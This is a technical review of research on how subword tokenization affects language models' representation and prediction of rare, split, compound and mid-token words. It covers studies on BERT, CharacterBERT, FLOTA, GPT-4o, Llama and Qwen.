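BERT learned by filling in blanks in sentences, so a sentence such as "A lime is a ___" can test what it has learned about a word. Its top answers include "fruit" for "lime", but for "kumquat" they are "noun", "horse" and "dog". In *Rare Words*, Schick and Schütze (2019) built a large test of this kind from WordNet. BERT had to supply a broader category for a word ("fruit" for "lingonberry"), another thing of the same kind ("pizza" for "samosa") or an opposite. The test phrased most questions in several ways and counted only the best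 result, so that an awkward phrasing wouldn't hide what BERT had learned.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of the first correct answer in BERT's ranking for word $i$. A correct first guess earns 1, a correct second guess earns 0.5, and anything below the hundredth guess earns nothing. The columns show how often the words occurred in just under a billion words of Wikipedia text:

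| BERT had to supply | Fewer than 10 times | 10–99 times | 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broader category | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
| Another thing of the same kind | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| An opposite | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |

Apart from the dip in the last row, BERT and its larger version clearly do worse on rarer words. That dip may be chance, because the two rarer groups contain only about a hundred words with opposites.

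This doesn't show how much of the problem comes from splitting, because BERT's vocabulary has only about 30,000 tokens and it must split nearly all the words in the rarest group. Schick and Schütze blame some of the failures on bad splits, such as un + ic + y + cle for "unicycle" and una + cc + ess + ible for "unaccessible". But BERT also failed on "salsify", a root vegetable whose name has no smaller meaningful parts, so no better split was available.

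They tested one possible cause, that a split word takes up several positions, and it doesn't seem to matter much. For each split word, they searched for a single input vector that affected the surrounding words in the same way as the fragments did. BERT scored almost as well with this vector as with the fragments. But the vector also reproduces any errors the fragments cause, so the experiment doesn't show whether a properly trained token for the whole word would have done better.

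### Word pairs matched for frequency

Garí Soler and colleagues went further in separating the two causes. They measured whether a model's vectors rank words correctly by similarity, using about 100,000 pairs of English words in which BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. They kept nouns apart from verbs, and words with one sense apart from words with several, because both differences affect the similarity scores.

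For each word, they collected ten sentences from a web corpus and averaged the word's internal vectors across them. If the tokenizer had split the word, they first averaged the vectors of its fragments. They then computed the cosine similarity of each pair and compared it with a measure based on WordNet's tree of categories,

$$\text{sim}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{2\,\text{depth}(c)}{\text{depth}(s_1) + \text{depth}(s_2)},$$

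where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two senses and $c$ is the most specific category that contains both. "Accordion" and "guitar" score 0.80, while "ethanol" and "fuel" score 0.46. The final result is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model and WordNet order the pairs identically and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

WordNet captures meaning only roughly. Its measure correlates with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.64 for nouns in three standard collections and at 0.10 to 0.50 for verbs, so a model whose ratings matched people's perfectly would still score far below 1 on this test.

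In the full collection, the single-sense nouns in unsplit pairs were about 160 times as common as those in pairs where both words were split. Garí Soler and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only the words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion. This reduced the difference to a factor of about four, so the groups were only partly matched for frequency.

They also tested CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector for each word from its letters and never splits anything. This gives a useful control. If fragments cause the trouble, CharacterBERT should do equally well on all three kinds of pair. In this table, "one" and "both" refer to BERT's splits for both models:

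| Words | BERT: neither | BERT: one | BERT: both | CharacterBERT: neither | CharacterBERT: one | CharacterBERT: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Nouns, several senses | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Verbs, one sense | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Verbs, several senses | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

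Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that splitting harms the representation of many words, but most of the decline in BERT's scores seems to come from the words themselves, perhaps because the split ones are still rarer. BERT's scores fall in three of the four rows, although only the fall for single-sense nouns is statistically significant. CharacterBERT's scores fall in the same three rows. They drop by 0.05 for single-sense nouns, compared with 0.08 for BERT, and by more than BERT's for verbs.

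CharacterBERT is an imperfect control because it trained on partly different text, and a model that works from letters may have its own difficulties with unusual words. The matched set also contains only 387 pairs of single-sense verbs. Still, the table suggests that splitting alone does little damage to words in this frequency range.

Among nouns with several senses, BERT unexpectedly does no worse on those the tokenizer splits than on those it leaves whole. This is probably because of which nouns ended up in each group, since CharacterBERT's scores follow the same pattern without any splitting. Garí Soler and colleagues considered whether the unsplit nouns were unusually ambiguous, but the unsplit verbs have even more senses and don't show the same pattern.

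### Split words start behind and catch up

Splitting makes a clearer difference in the early layers. In three of the four groups (all but the nouns with several senses), BERT's early layers gave worse results for pairs with split words than for unsplit pairs. Results for split words then improved from layer to layer, while those for unsplit words stayed fairly steady. ELECTRA and XLNet, two other models of the same period, showed the same tendency.

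This is expected because a fragment shares its input embedding with every other word that contains it, and the model needs several layers to combine the fragments. CharacterBERT has no fragments to combine, and its results changed much less between layers. The best layer also differs between split and unsplit words, so a researcher who takes every word's representation from the same early layer will overstate the harm from splitting.

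Surrounding sentences seem to help split words a little more than whole ones. Without any surrounding text, BERT's correlation for pairs of single-sense nouns was 0.37 to 0.43 when neither word was split and 0.28 to 0.29 when both were, depending on how common the words were. Providing ten sentences per word raised the correlation by 0.09 to 0.15 for unsplit pairs and by 0.14 to 0.18 for split pairs.

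More fragments don't necessarily lower the score. Among single-sense nouns where both words were split, BERT scored 0.37 for pairs with up to five fragments in total and 0.49 for pairs with more. Garí Soler and colleagues had expected the opposite. They had also expected long fragments to carry most of the meaning, but using only the longest fragment of each word cut the correlation for these nouns from 0.43 to 0.26 in the full collection, so BERT evidently spreads information about a word over all its fragments.

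### Two split words look too similar

When BERT's tokenizer splits both words in a pair, their vectors tend to be closer together than those of two unsplit words, even though both groups of pairs have the same distribution of WordNet similarities. A vector similarity that is high for unsplit words may therefore be only average for split ones, and a search system that ranks words by similarity could rank split words too high.

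This may be partly because fragments that continue a word resemble each other. In BERT, they appear in similar positions, always attached to something before them. But at the input they are only slightly more alike than other tokens. Two random continuation fragments have an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for two tokens that begin words. CharacterBERT's similarities for these pairs are also high, so something else must contribute too.

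The practical drawback of splitting is easier to see in a second test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Garí Soler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on unsplit words, using only the similarity of the word's two vectors as input. With BERT's vectors, the classifier was right 70% of the time on new unsplit words, but only 57% of the time when the tokenizer split the word in both sentences. Guessing would give 50%. With CharacterBERT's vectors, accuracy was 67% on the first group of words and 66% on the second.

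Splitting does seem to be responsible here, since the model without fragments had no such drop. But the lost accuracy may come from the classifier's cutoff rather than from lost meaning. The classifier learned its cutoff from unsplit words, and similarities run higher for split ones, so it labeled most split pairs with different meanings as having the same meaning. It correctly identified only 18 of those 97 pairs. A separate cutoff for split words might recover some of the lost accuracy.

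### Splits that keep the root whole

A split word should keep its meaning better when one of the pieces is its root. Garí Soler and colleagues used a database of English roots and affixes to compare words whose roots the tokenizer had left intact with words such as "saltshaker" (salts + hak + er), where it had cut through a root. Correlations were higher with intact roots in 15 of 18 comparisons across BERT, ELECTRA and XLNet. The largest gains came when both words in a pair were split. For nouns with several senses, ELECTRA's correlation was 0.57 with intact roots and 0.41 without.

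In the three exceptions, the models did worse with intact roots. BERT did worse on single-sense nouns when both words were split (0.35 against 0.40), and BERT and ELECTRA each did slightly worse on verbs with several senses when one word was split.

CharacterBERT also helps check whether words with intact roots are simply easier. For nouns with several senses, it did slightly worse on the words with intact roots, so ELECTRA's advantage on them probably comes from the split. For verbs with several senses, CharacterBERT scored 0.54 on pairs with intact roots and 0.30 on the others, a bigger gap than BERT's 0.48 and 0.32, so the two groups of verbs must differ in some way unrelated to tokens.

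A cleaner approach is to give the model the same word split in two different ways. Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, did this with derived words, which combine a stem with prefixes or suffixes. BERT's own split of "superbizarre" begins with "superb", which suggests the opposite meaning. Their alternative split uses only tokens already in BERT's vocabulary and separates the prefix from the stem with a hyphen, as super + - + bizarre. The hyphen is needed because the vocabulary usually has the stem only in the form that begins a word. For suffixes, the method also restores missing letters, so "applausive" becomes applause + ive.

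They fine-tuned BERT with each kind of split to place single words in one of two classes, and tested it on words that weren't in the fine-tuning data. One task was to predict whether a word came mostly from positive or negative Amazon reviews. The others were to tell words in physics papers from words in computer science papers, and words in entertainment forums on Reddit from words in discussion forums. The datasets held between 85,000 and 240,000 words. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false ones, averaged over 20 training runs:

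| Task | BERT's own splits | Splits at prefixes and suffixes | Stem only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.624 | 0.639 | 0.573 |
| Physics or computer science | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.697 |
| Entertainment or discussion | 0.664 | 0.701 | 0.684 |

The gains are modest but reliable, since scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.003 between runs. They also look larger next to human performance, which was only 71% to 78% correct on a sample of these words because it is hard to tell where many of them came from.

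The words were the same in both conditions, so rarity can't explain the difference, but it does affect how large the difference is. The better splits helped with words that occurred up to 500 times in the data. For more common words, BERT's own splits did about as well, and on the reviews they did better. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that BERT can learn the meaning of a fairly common word from its usual fragments, however badly those match its parts. For example, "mobilize" becomes mob + ili + ze, but it occurs 6,904 times in Wikipedia, so BERT had many chances to learn what that sequence means. "Templatize" (te + mp + lat + ize) doesn't occur there at all, so BERT has to infer its meaning from the fragments, most of which are useless.

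The worst splits fuse a prefix with the start of the stem. BERT splits "overseasoned" into overseas + oned, and models with this split gave the correct class, negative, an average probability of 0.219, compared with 0.956 for over + - + seasoned. The researchers picked this example from the most extreme ones. BERT's tokenizer broke the stem in about 90% of words with a prefix but only half of those with a suffix. Splitting between the affix and the stem instead improved accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for words with a prefix and 1.3 for those with a suffix.

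Much of the benefit seems to come from giving the stem its own token. A model that saw every affix replaced by a meaningless placeholder did about as well as ordinary BERT at telling physics from computer science and better at telling the two kinds of forum apart. It did much worse on the reviews, where a prefix such as "un-" can reverse the meaning. So for a new derived word, a model mainly needs a token it already has a good vector for, which the standard split often fails to produce.

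### Why better splits can lower similarity scores

Finding the stem in this way requires lists of prefixes and suffixes. A later paper, *An Embarrassingly Simple Method to Mitigate Undesirable Properties* (Hofmann, Schütze and Pierrehumbert, 2022), introduced FLOTA (Few Longest Token Approximation), which doesn't need the lists. FLOTA finds the longest vocabulary entry anywhere in the word, sets it aside, and repeats with what is left. For "undesirable" it finds "desirable" first and then "un", while WordPiece, which has to start from the left, produces und + es + ira + ble. FLOTA stops after a fixed number of tokens, so it sometimes leaves out part of the word.

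On about 11,000 two-part words whose parts were both in the vocabulary, FLOTA's first two tokens matched the correct split 90% of the time for BERT, compared with 66% for the standard tokenizer. For GPT-2, the figures were 86% and 63%.

Hofmann and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to sort scientific paper titles into 20 subfields. With the smaller training sets, FLOTA raised the F1 score on the test titles from 0.470 to 0.485 for BERT and from 0.324 to 0.382 for GPT-2, but lowered it from 0.454 to 0.428 for XLNet. With ten times as many training titles, FLOTA improved all three models' scores, though BERT's rose by only 0.002. XLNet may have had less to gain because it uses the unigram method, whose splits were already better.

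When Garí Soler and colleagues used FLOTA with BERT in their similarity test, the results got worse in every case. The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.34 for single-sense nouns when both words in a pair were split, and from 0.33 to 0.16 for verbs with several senses.

Missing letters explain only a little of this. FLOTA left out part of a word in 10% to 21% of the pairs, depending on the group, but it also did worse than the standard tokenizer on the pairs it kept complete. A more likely reason is that BERT had never trained on these splits. The title classifiers could adjust to them during fine-tuning, while the similarity test used BERT as it was. Busigin and Pinter's results with Llama 2 support this explanation, since \_advance + d keeps the verb whole and still fails. The classifiers also used a vector for the whole title, where one bad word does little harm, while the similarity test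 depended on each word's vector.

*Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes a medical language model that addresses this mismatch by also using FLOTA during further pre-training, so that the model trains on the tokens FLOTA selects. But training with the new splits may not be enough. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023), an entry in a contest for models trained on very little text, lists FLOTA among the approaches that were "not entirely successful".

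A split that looks better can therefore worsen results if the model hasn't been trained on it. This also limits what the derived-word experiments show about everyday use, because they too fine-tuned BERT on the new splits before testing it.

### Compounds hold up well

Compounds such as "quizmaker" should be the easy case, since they contain both of their words in full. In *Will it Unblend?*, Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein (2020) tested BERT on words that had just appeared in the *New York Times* for the first time. They averaged the vectors of a compound's fragments, then replaced the compound in the same sentence with its two words written separately ("quiz maker") and averaged those vectors. If BERT recovers the two words from the fragments, the averages should be similar.

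They were very similar at every layer, both for 121 compounds with an obvious meaning and for 49 with a less obvious one, such as "deathbox" for a dangerous car. BERT found the parts of the new words even though the words were split and so rare that it had probably seen few, if any, of them in training.

Blends, which drop some letters from the words they combine, did much worse. The vectors of blends like "shoptics" ("shop" + "optics") were far from those of their parts, most of all in the early layers. To test whether the missing letters caused this, Pinter and colleagues removed letters from ordinary compounds, turning "bow" + "person" into "boerson". The altered compounds did nearly as badly as real blends.

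Correcting the split barely improved BERT's results. The corrected split of "shoptics" was sh + op + tics, which separates the letters that both source words share (op) from the rest. BERT also did well on compounds despite many misplaced breaks, which suggests that its layers can make up for a bad split as long as all the letters are there. *CompoundPiece* (2023) calls compounds "hard" when the tokenizer's breaks miss the boundary between the two words, and suggests that these may be more difficult for models.

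A model can find the parts of a compound without understanding how they relate. BERT could produce the same vector for "quizmaker" and "quiz maker" without representing that the maker makes the quiz. *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models* (Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2024) surveys evidence that gives reasons to doubt that models represent such relations. Adding the vectors of a phrase's parts comes close to BERT's vector for the whole phrase, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. But in a study of phrase similarity, the models' scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6 overall. The correlation was only about 0.2 for pairs with the same words in the opposite order, such as "law school" and "school law", because much of the apparent agreement came from shared words.

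### Shared tokens in GPT-4 and Llama 3

There seem to be few tests of how splitting affects meaning in generative models. The most thorough is Haslett's *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals mainly with Chinese. Most Chinese characters contain a radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" and "stem" both contain the radical for "grass". The encoding standard lists characters with the same radical together, so their first one or two bytes are often the same. As a result, they often share their first token when a tokenizer splits them.

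The experiment is possible because first tokens and radicals don't match perfectly. In GPT-4o, the characters for "camel" and "tailbone" share their first token but have different radicals, while those for "camel" and "extra horse" have the same radical but different first tokens. Haslett compared each character with four others, one for each combination of same or different radical and same or different first token, and chose the four to be about equally common.

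GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 rated how similar pairs of characters were in meaning on a scale from 1 to 5. Sharing a first token raised the rating by 0.26 points in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama, while sharing a radical raised it by 0.55 and 0.72. These figures control for the characters' similarity according to fastText, which treats each character as a whole. When the models were asked whether two characters have the same radical, a shared first token affected both models' answers more than a shared radical did. The shared token raised GPT-4o's probability of answering "yes" by 0.54, compared with 0.37 for a shared radical.

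The effect also appears outside Chinese. Haslett gave the models groups of five words from 12 European languages and asked which word was unlike the others. In one English group, all five words ended in "-ing". GPT-4's tokenizer made "ing" the last token of four of them, but the last token of "whimpering" was "pering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o chose the word with the odd token 34% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 chose it 26% of the time. Guessing would give 20%. All three models showed the effect in English, despite the huge amount of English in their training data.

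These experiments show the influence of misleading fragments more directly than any of the work on BERT, and frequency can't explain their results. But they only compare split words with other split words, so they can't show whether a whole-word token would have been better.

Haslett compared whole and split characters in two further experiments, and GPT-4 did better on the split ones. In the first, GPT-4 was asked whether two characters had the same radical. When they did, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.99 if each character was split into three bytes and 0.22 if each had its own token. In the second, which never mentioned radicals, GPT-4 picked out the one character with a different radical 99% of the time for split characters and 41% for whole ones. The split characters were also rarer, which should have made them harder for GPT-4.

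This is less surprising than it looks, because most characters with the same radical begin with the same byte. A model can therefore often answer by comparing first tokens, which it can't do when a character is a single token. The result concerns how characters are written more than what they mean. But it does suggest that whole-word tokens have a drawback, which is that they hide parts that words have in common. "Government" and "governor" are single tokens in GPT-4, so neither token indicates that the word contains "govern".

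Haslett presented the characters and words with almost no context, and acknowledged that a real sentence would weaken the effect. The models are also old now. There seems to be no test that gives a current model rare words in full sentences, with and without a trained token for each word, and checks whether it gets their meaning right.

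## What splitting costs when the model must produce a word

A model that reads "encodified" receives all three fragments, \_enc + od + ified, before it needs a vector for the whole word. A model that writes the word has to choose them one at a time, so the probability of the word $w$ after the preceding text $c$ is a product:

$$P(w \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(t_i \mid c, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

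where $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the word's fragments.

The model also has to end the word, but a word's last fragment doesn't show that the word is complete, because the space after it belongs to the next token. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to treat a word as finished only when the next token begins with a space. Otherwise, the probability of "lap" would include the probability of longer words that begin with the same token, such as "lapin".

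### One first fragment, many possible words

Splitting a word into more tokens doesn't necessarily make the model underestimate its probability, even though that probability is a product of numbers below 1. In a perfect model, the probability of "\_enc" would be the sum of the probabilities of all the words that begin with that token, and the probabilities of the later tokens would divide this sum correctly among those words. Splitting does harm only when the model gets this division wrong.

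Suppose that "encodified" is the best word for a sentence and should have a probability of 0.03, that "encodings" should have a probability of 0.01, and that no other word beginning with "\_enc" fits.

| | Correct probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "\_enc" after the preceding text | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| "odings" after "\_enc" | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| "od" after "\_enc" | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| "ified" after "od" | 1.00 | 0.80 |
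| "encodings" as a whole | 0.01 | 0.036 |
| "encodified" as a whole | 0.03 | 0.0032 |

This model gives the first fragment exactly the right probability. It then gives too much to "odings", which followed "\_enc" far more often in training, so "encodified" ends up with about a ninth of the probability it should have. The wrong word, "encodings", is now 11 times as likely as the right one, and the model can't change "\_enc" once it has written it.

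With its own token, "encodified" wouldn't have to compete for a share of "\_enc", though that token would get very little training.

### What a token of its own is worth

Lesci and colleagues directly measured how the probability of a string such as "hello" would change if the vocabulary had no token for it.

The effect of splitting a word is hard to isolate. Comparing "hello" with a split word such as "appoggiatura" would mostly measure the difference in their frequency. Having one model score "hello" both whole and as he + llo is also unfair, because the model has trained on only one of the two forms. Training a second model without the token would be a fairer test, but repeating this for thousands of tokens would take far too much compute.

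The solution relies on the arbitrary cutoff in the ranked list of BPE or WordPiece tokens. With a limit of 32,000, the candidate ranked 31,990th enters the vocabulary and the one ranked 32,010th doesn't, although the two strings are about equally common. If the model's probabilities for such strings jump at the cutoff, being in the vocabulary must cause the jump. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design and use it to compare, for example, students just above and just below a pass mark.

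Lesci and colleagues built a tokenizer with 320,000 ranked tokens and cut the list at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000. They trained small Llama-style models with these vocabularies and recorded the average log-probability $Y_v$ of each string $v$ in new text. For the strings in a window of 5,000 ranks around the cutoff, they then fitted

$$Y_v = \alpha + \beta r_v + \psi W_v + \text{noise},$$

where $r_v$ is the string's rank and $W_v$ is 1 if it has its own token and 0 if it is split. The term $\beta r_v$ absorbs the gradual decline in frequency, and $\psi$ is the size of the jump.

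$\psi$ is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so a difference of one nat means that one probability is $e$, or about 2.7, times the other. In a BPE model with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 (about 1 in 2,250), and those just outside had −10.60 (about 1 in 40,000). The gap of 2.88 nats is a factor of about 18, though the paper gives it as 17. For WordPiece the gap was 2.51 nats, a factor of about 12. The probabilities of split strings also varied more from one context to another.

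Rarity can't explain a jump between neighbours in the ranking, so this is the cleanest evidence that splitting itself does harm. Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no effect, so the harm is avoidable in principle. A tokenizer turns each string into exactly one sequence of tokens, so a model that has learned the true probabilities must give that sequence the same probability as the string, however many tokens it contains.

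If an untrained model gives all 32,000 tokens equal probability, a one-token string has a probability of 1/32,000 and a two-token string has that number squared, a gap of about 10.4 nats. The gap fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of training, then slowly grew over the remaining 48,000, even though the model's predictions kept improving.

Nobody seems to have a good explanation for the growth, though repeated text may contribute. The batch sizes imply about 13 billion tokens of training on a 6-gigabyte dataset, so these models probably saw each document eight or nine times. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* shows that repetition can change the result of a tokenizer comparison. In that study, changing the tokenizer tended to favour the languages with the most training text when the models trained on repeated data, but the pattern reversed when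 they saw each text only once.

The effect was smaller in larger models, but it didn't keep shrinking. It was about 1 nat at 850 million parameters, which would make a string 2.7 times less likely without its token, and it was similar at 340 million. It didn't decline during training in either model. Two similar results are weak evidence for the size of the effect in a model such as Qwen3-32B, which is nearly 40 times larger than the 850-million-parameter model. The experiments also covered mainly English text, and the estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, which are only moderately rare with a 32,000-token vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues think it extends further because their fitted lines are almost flat, but a technical term that occurs twenty times in the training data is far from the cutoff.

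### Bigger vocabularies and the rarest words

If having a token raises a word's probability this much, a larger vocabulary ought to help rare words. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, found the opposite. They trained models of 85 million parameters on the same text with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens, five times each, and added up the losses of a split word's fragments so that the totals were comparable. (The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct text, so lower is better.)

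The loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by about 0.1 nats from the smallest vocabulary to the largest. The loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 to 13.40, so the model gave those words about one-ninth the probability. Overall loss still fell, from 3.179 to 3.136, because the common words make up about three quarters of the text. The rise for rare words was smaller with three times as much training data (10.20 to 11.79) and larger in a model with 450 million parameters (9.69 to 12.76).

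This is consistent with the jump at the cutoff, which compares strings within one model, whereas a larger vocabulary changes the whole model. Words that get their own tokens late in BPE training have very few training examples. The model may also get worse at words that stay split, because the fragments they share with a related word occur less often once that word gets its own token. An average over the 20,000 rarest words can't show how much each effect contributes.

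Making the model larger didn't have this drawback. In the Pythia family, whose models share a tokenizer and training data, loss on the common words fell from 4.48 nats at 160 million parameters to 3.38 at 6.9 billion, and Chung and Kim saw no rise in loss on rare words.

### Do fragments let a model build new words?

If "restor", "ing" and "ation" are tokens, a translation system that can produce "restoring" already has most of what it needs for "restoration". The Huffman codes that Wolleb and colleagues used in place of BPE remove this advantage, because their symbols are unrelated to spelling. These are their results with 32,000 symbols:

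| Translation | BLEU, Huffman | BLEU, BPE | COMET, Huffman | COMET, BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 23.1 | 26.4 | 0.804 | 0.837 |
| English to German | 19.8 | 22.5 | 0.712 | 0.772 |
| English to French | 27.9 | 30.9 | 0.746 | 0.784 |

Huffman coding reached 88% to 90% of BPE's BLEU score and 92% to 96% of its COMET score. Another Czech–German system, which kept only the 32,000 most frequent words and ignored the rest, scored 19.1 BLEU. Giving the remaining words arbitrary codes therefore added 4.0 points, and replacing those codes with pieces of spelling added another 3.3.

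Even those 3.3 points aren't all due to meaningful fragments. BPE could represent the 0.55% of Czech words that were missing from the training data, while the Huffman system had to mark them as unknown. BPE also used one vocabulary for both languages.

The Huffman systems were surprisingly good at writing multi-symbol words. A wrong second symbol can produce a code that belongs to no word, but such codes were less than 0.1% of the output for every language pair. A transformer can evidently learn which sequences are words even when the parts are meaningless, as long as it has seen those words in training. New words have no code, so the study can't show how well fragments work for them, the one case where a model really needs fragments.

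More recent work on a larger model also suggests that short sequences are a major benefit. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) started with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads and writes single bytes, then added the effects of subword tokens one at a time. Processing four times as much text for the same amount of computation helped a lot. Marking where each token would begin also helped a lot, and part of that gain remained when they removed the marks for testing. Training the model to predict whole tokens instead of bytes made it worse. Gigant and colleagues conclude that the boundaries carry useful information about word structure, so meaningful fragments could matter more than the Huffman study suggests. However, they measured average loss on English web text, which doesn't show the effect on rare words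 separately.

### Predicting rare words in Russian

In *Learn Your Tokens*, Thawani, Ghanekar and colleagues (2023) counted how often small models predict a rare word correctly. They trained the models on 10,000 Russian paragraphs and tested them on predicting the next word. They called a word rare if it occurred fewer than 10 times in the training text and frequent if more than 45 times. Two of their models compress each word into four vectors, process the text word by word, and then spell out the next word one character or byte at a time.

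| Model | Rare words correct | Frequent words correct |
|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 0.11% | 7.20% |
| Bytes | 0.00% | 4.36% |
| Characters | 0.28% | 9.84% |
| Bytes, compressed into words | 5.90% | 42.90% |
| Characters, compressed into words | 6.78% | 44.17% |

The subword model got only about one rare word in 900 right, but this is poor evidence about subword tokens in general. The model used GPT-2's tokenizer, which is built for English and breaks Russian into very small pieces. The models were trained on only 1.18 million words, repeated 100 times. The baseline's accuracy was also odd in other languages, at 14% of words in English but 41% in French.

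Rarity lowers accuracy even without subword tokens. The best model in the table has no subword vocabulary, and its accuracy still fell from 44.17% to 6.78%. Splitting words into fragments may have made the subword model's drop steeper, but a word with fewer than ten examples would be hard for any model to predict.

There seems to be no comparable count for a current large model. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that being able to represent a new word isn't enough to learn it from a few examples, and cites a series of studies in which models struggled to use unfamiliar words. Its method replaces every new word with the same placeholder token, so the model has to work out the meaning from context instead of spelling.

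A different kind of test suggests that the number of fragments matters less than one might expect. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well 39 model configurations produced words that met spelling constraints. They did worse on longer words, which also have more tokens. The correlation between length and success was −0.446 with token count held constant, while the correlation between token count and success was only −0.110 with length held constant. The second correlation disappeared among five Qwen models with the same tokenizer. However, the test measured the ability to find words that fit a spelling rule, which is a different skill from choosing the right word for a sentence.

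### How much context the fragments leave

Splitting a word also leaves less room for the text around it. A transformer can use only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window, and a word in five pieces takes up five of them. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) shows that smaller units can make prediction harder even when the window grows to compensate.

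They work with a simple kind of artificial text, a Markov source, in which each symbol depends only on the previous $k$ symbols. They replace every symbol with $M$ smaller pieces and make the window $M$ times as long, so that it nominally covers the same $w$ symbols. The increase in the lowest achievable loss is

$$L_{\text{pieces}}(Mw) - L_{\text{symbols}}(w) = D + M \cdot I(\Theta; X \mid \text{last } Mw \text{ pieces}).$$

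$D$ is the information lost because the window may begin in the middle of a symbol. It is zero once $w$ is greater than $k$, but the second term can remain. In that term, $I$ measures how much knowing $\Theta$, the position of the next piece $X$ within its symbol, would help predict $X$, given what is already in the window.

Their example has four symbols, written as pairs of bits: a = 00, b = 01, c = 10 and d = 11. Suppose the model's three-bit window contains 101. If the last two bits are a complete b, the next bit starts a new symbol. If the first two bits are a complete c, the final 1 has started another symbol, which must be c or d. The model can't tell these cases apart, so it has to make the same prediction in both. If the cases were equally common, and the next bit were always 0 in the first and always 1 in the second, the model could do no better than give 0 and 1 a probability of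 50% each.

This applies most directly to models that read bytes. Most subword tokenizers mark the space before a word, which shows where the word begins and leaves much less doubt about position.

The more relevant result for subword models, proved by Fesharaki and colleagues, is that a short window of tokens can do as well as a longer window of characters if the tokens reliably cover enough text. On a collection of English Wikipedia articles, windows of 128 tokens nearly always covered at least three to five times that many characters. The result depends on the windows that cover the least text rather than on the average token length, and a passage full of rare technical terms is likely to be one of those windows. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites an even stronger effect on some Markov sources, where transformers trained on characters ended up not using the context at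 all. With a suitable tokenizer, even a model that doesn't use context came close to the best possible score.

A few extra fragments in an English sentence probably make no practical difference to a model with a long context window. The loss is more serious for a language such as Odia. Qwen3's tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, so a full window holds about a tenth as much text. The theorems concern the best possible predictor on artificial sources, and Fesharaki and colleagues leave open whether a trained transformer would reach that limit.

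### Prompts that end in the middle of a token

The experiments with artificially split words showed that models cope fairly well when they read a word in an unusual split, but models are much worse at completing a word that has been split unusually. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that ends in "natural language processin". Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits "processin" into \_process + in, and the 1-billion-parameter model gives the obvious next letter, "g", a probability of only 0.002.

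The cause is the same as with \_advance + d. The tokenizer never splits "processing" this way, so \_process + in was always part of something else in the training text. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) reports the same difficulty in software that helps disabled people type letter by letter. In one example, the model gave the expected next letter a probability of 0.0047.

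English writers can usually avoid this by ending a prompt with a complete word and no trailing space, because most tokenizers don't let a token extend across a space into the next word. That doesn't work where words join without spaces. Across seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of the word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token. In German, where they also counted the joins within compounds, the share ranged from 3% to 38%. In computer code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

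This also affects compositional terms such as German compounds. *Eigelb*, "egg yolk", consists of *Ei* and *gelb*, but Qwen3's tokenizer splits it into \_E + igel + b. A prompt that ends after *Ei* looks complete to the writer, but in training, the token for *Ei* never continued as *Eigelb*.

To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues gave models a sentence to copy and supplied the beginning of the copy, stopping at a word boundary inside a token. They compared this with a prompt cut back to the previous token boundary. In one German sentence, the copy stopped after *Stein* and should have continued with *stufen*, making "stone steps". Qwen3-32B wrote *platten*, "slabs", although the correct word was in the prompt. With the end of the prompt cut back to *Ste*, it completed the word correctly. These are the overall results for that model:

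| | Ends at a token boundary | Ends inside a token | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizers usually split text, and therefore assign lower probabilities to unfamiliar token sequences.

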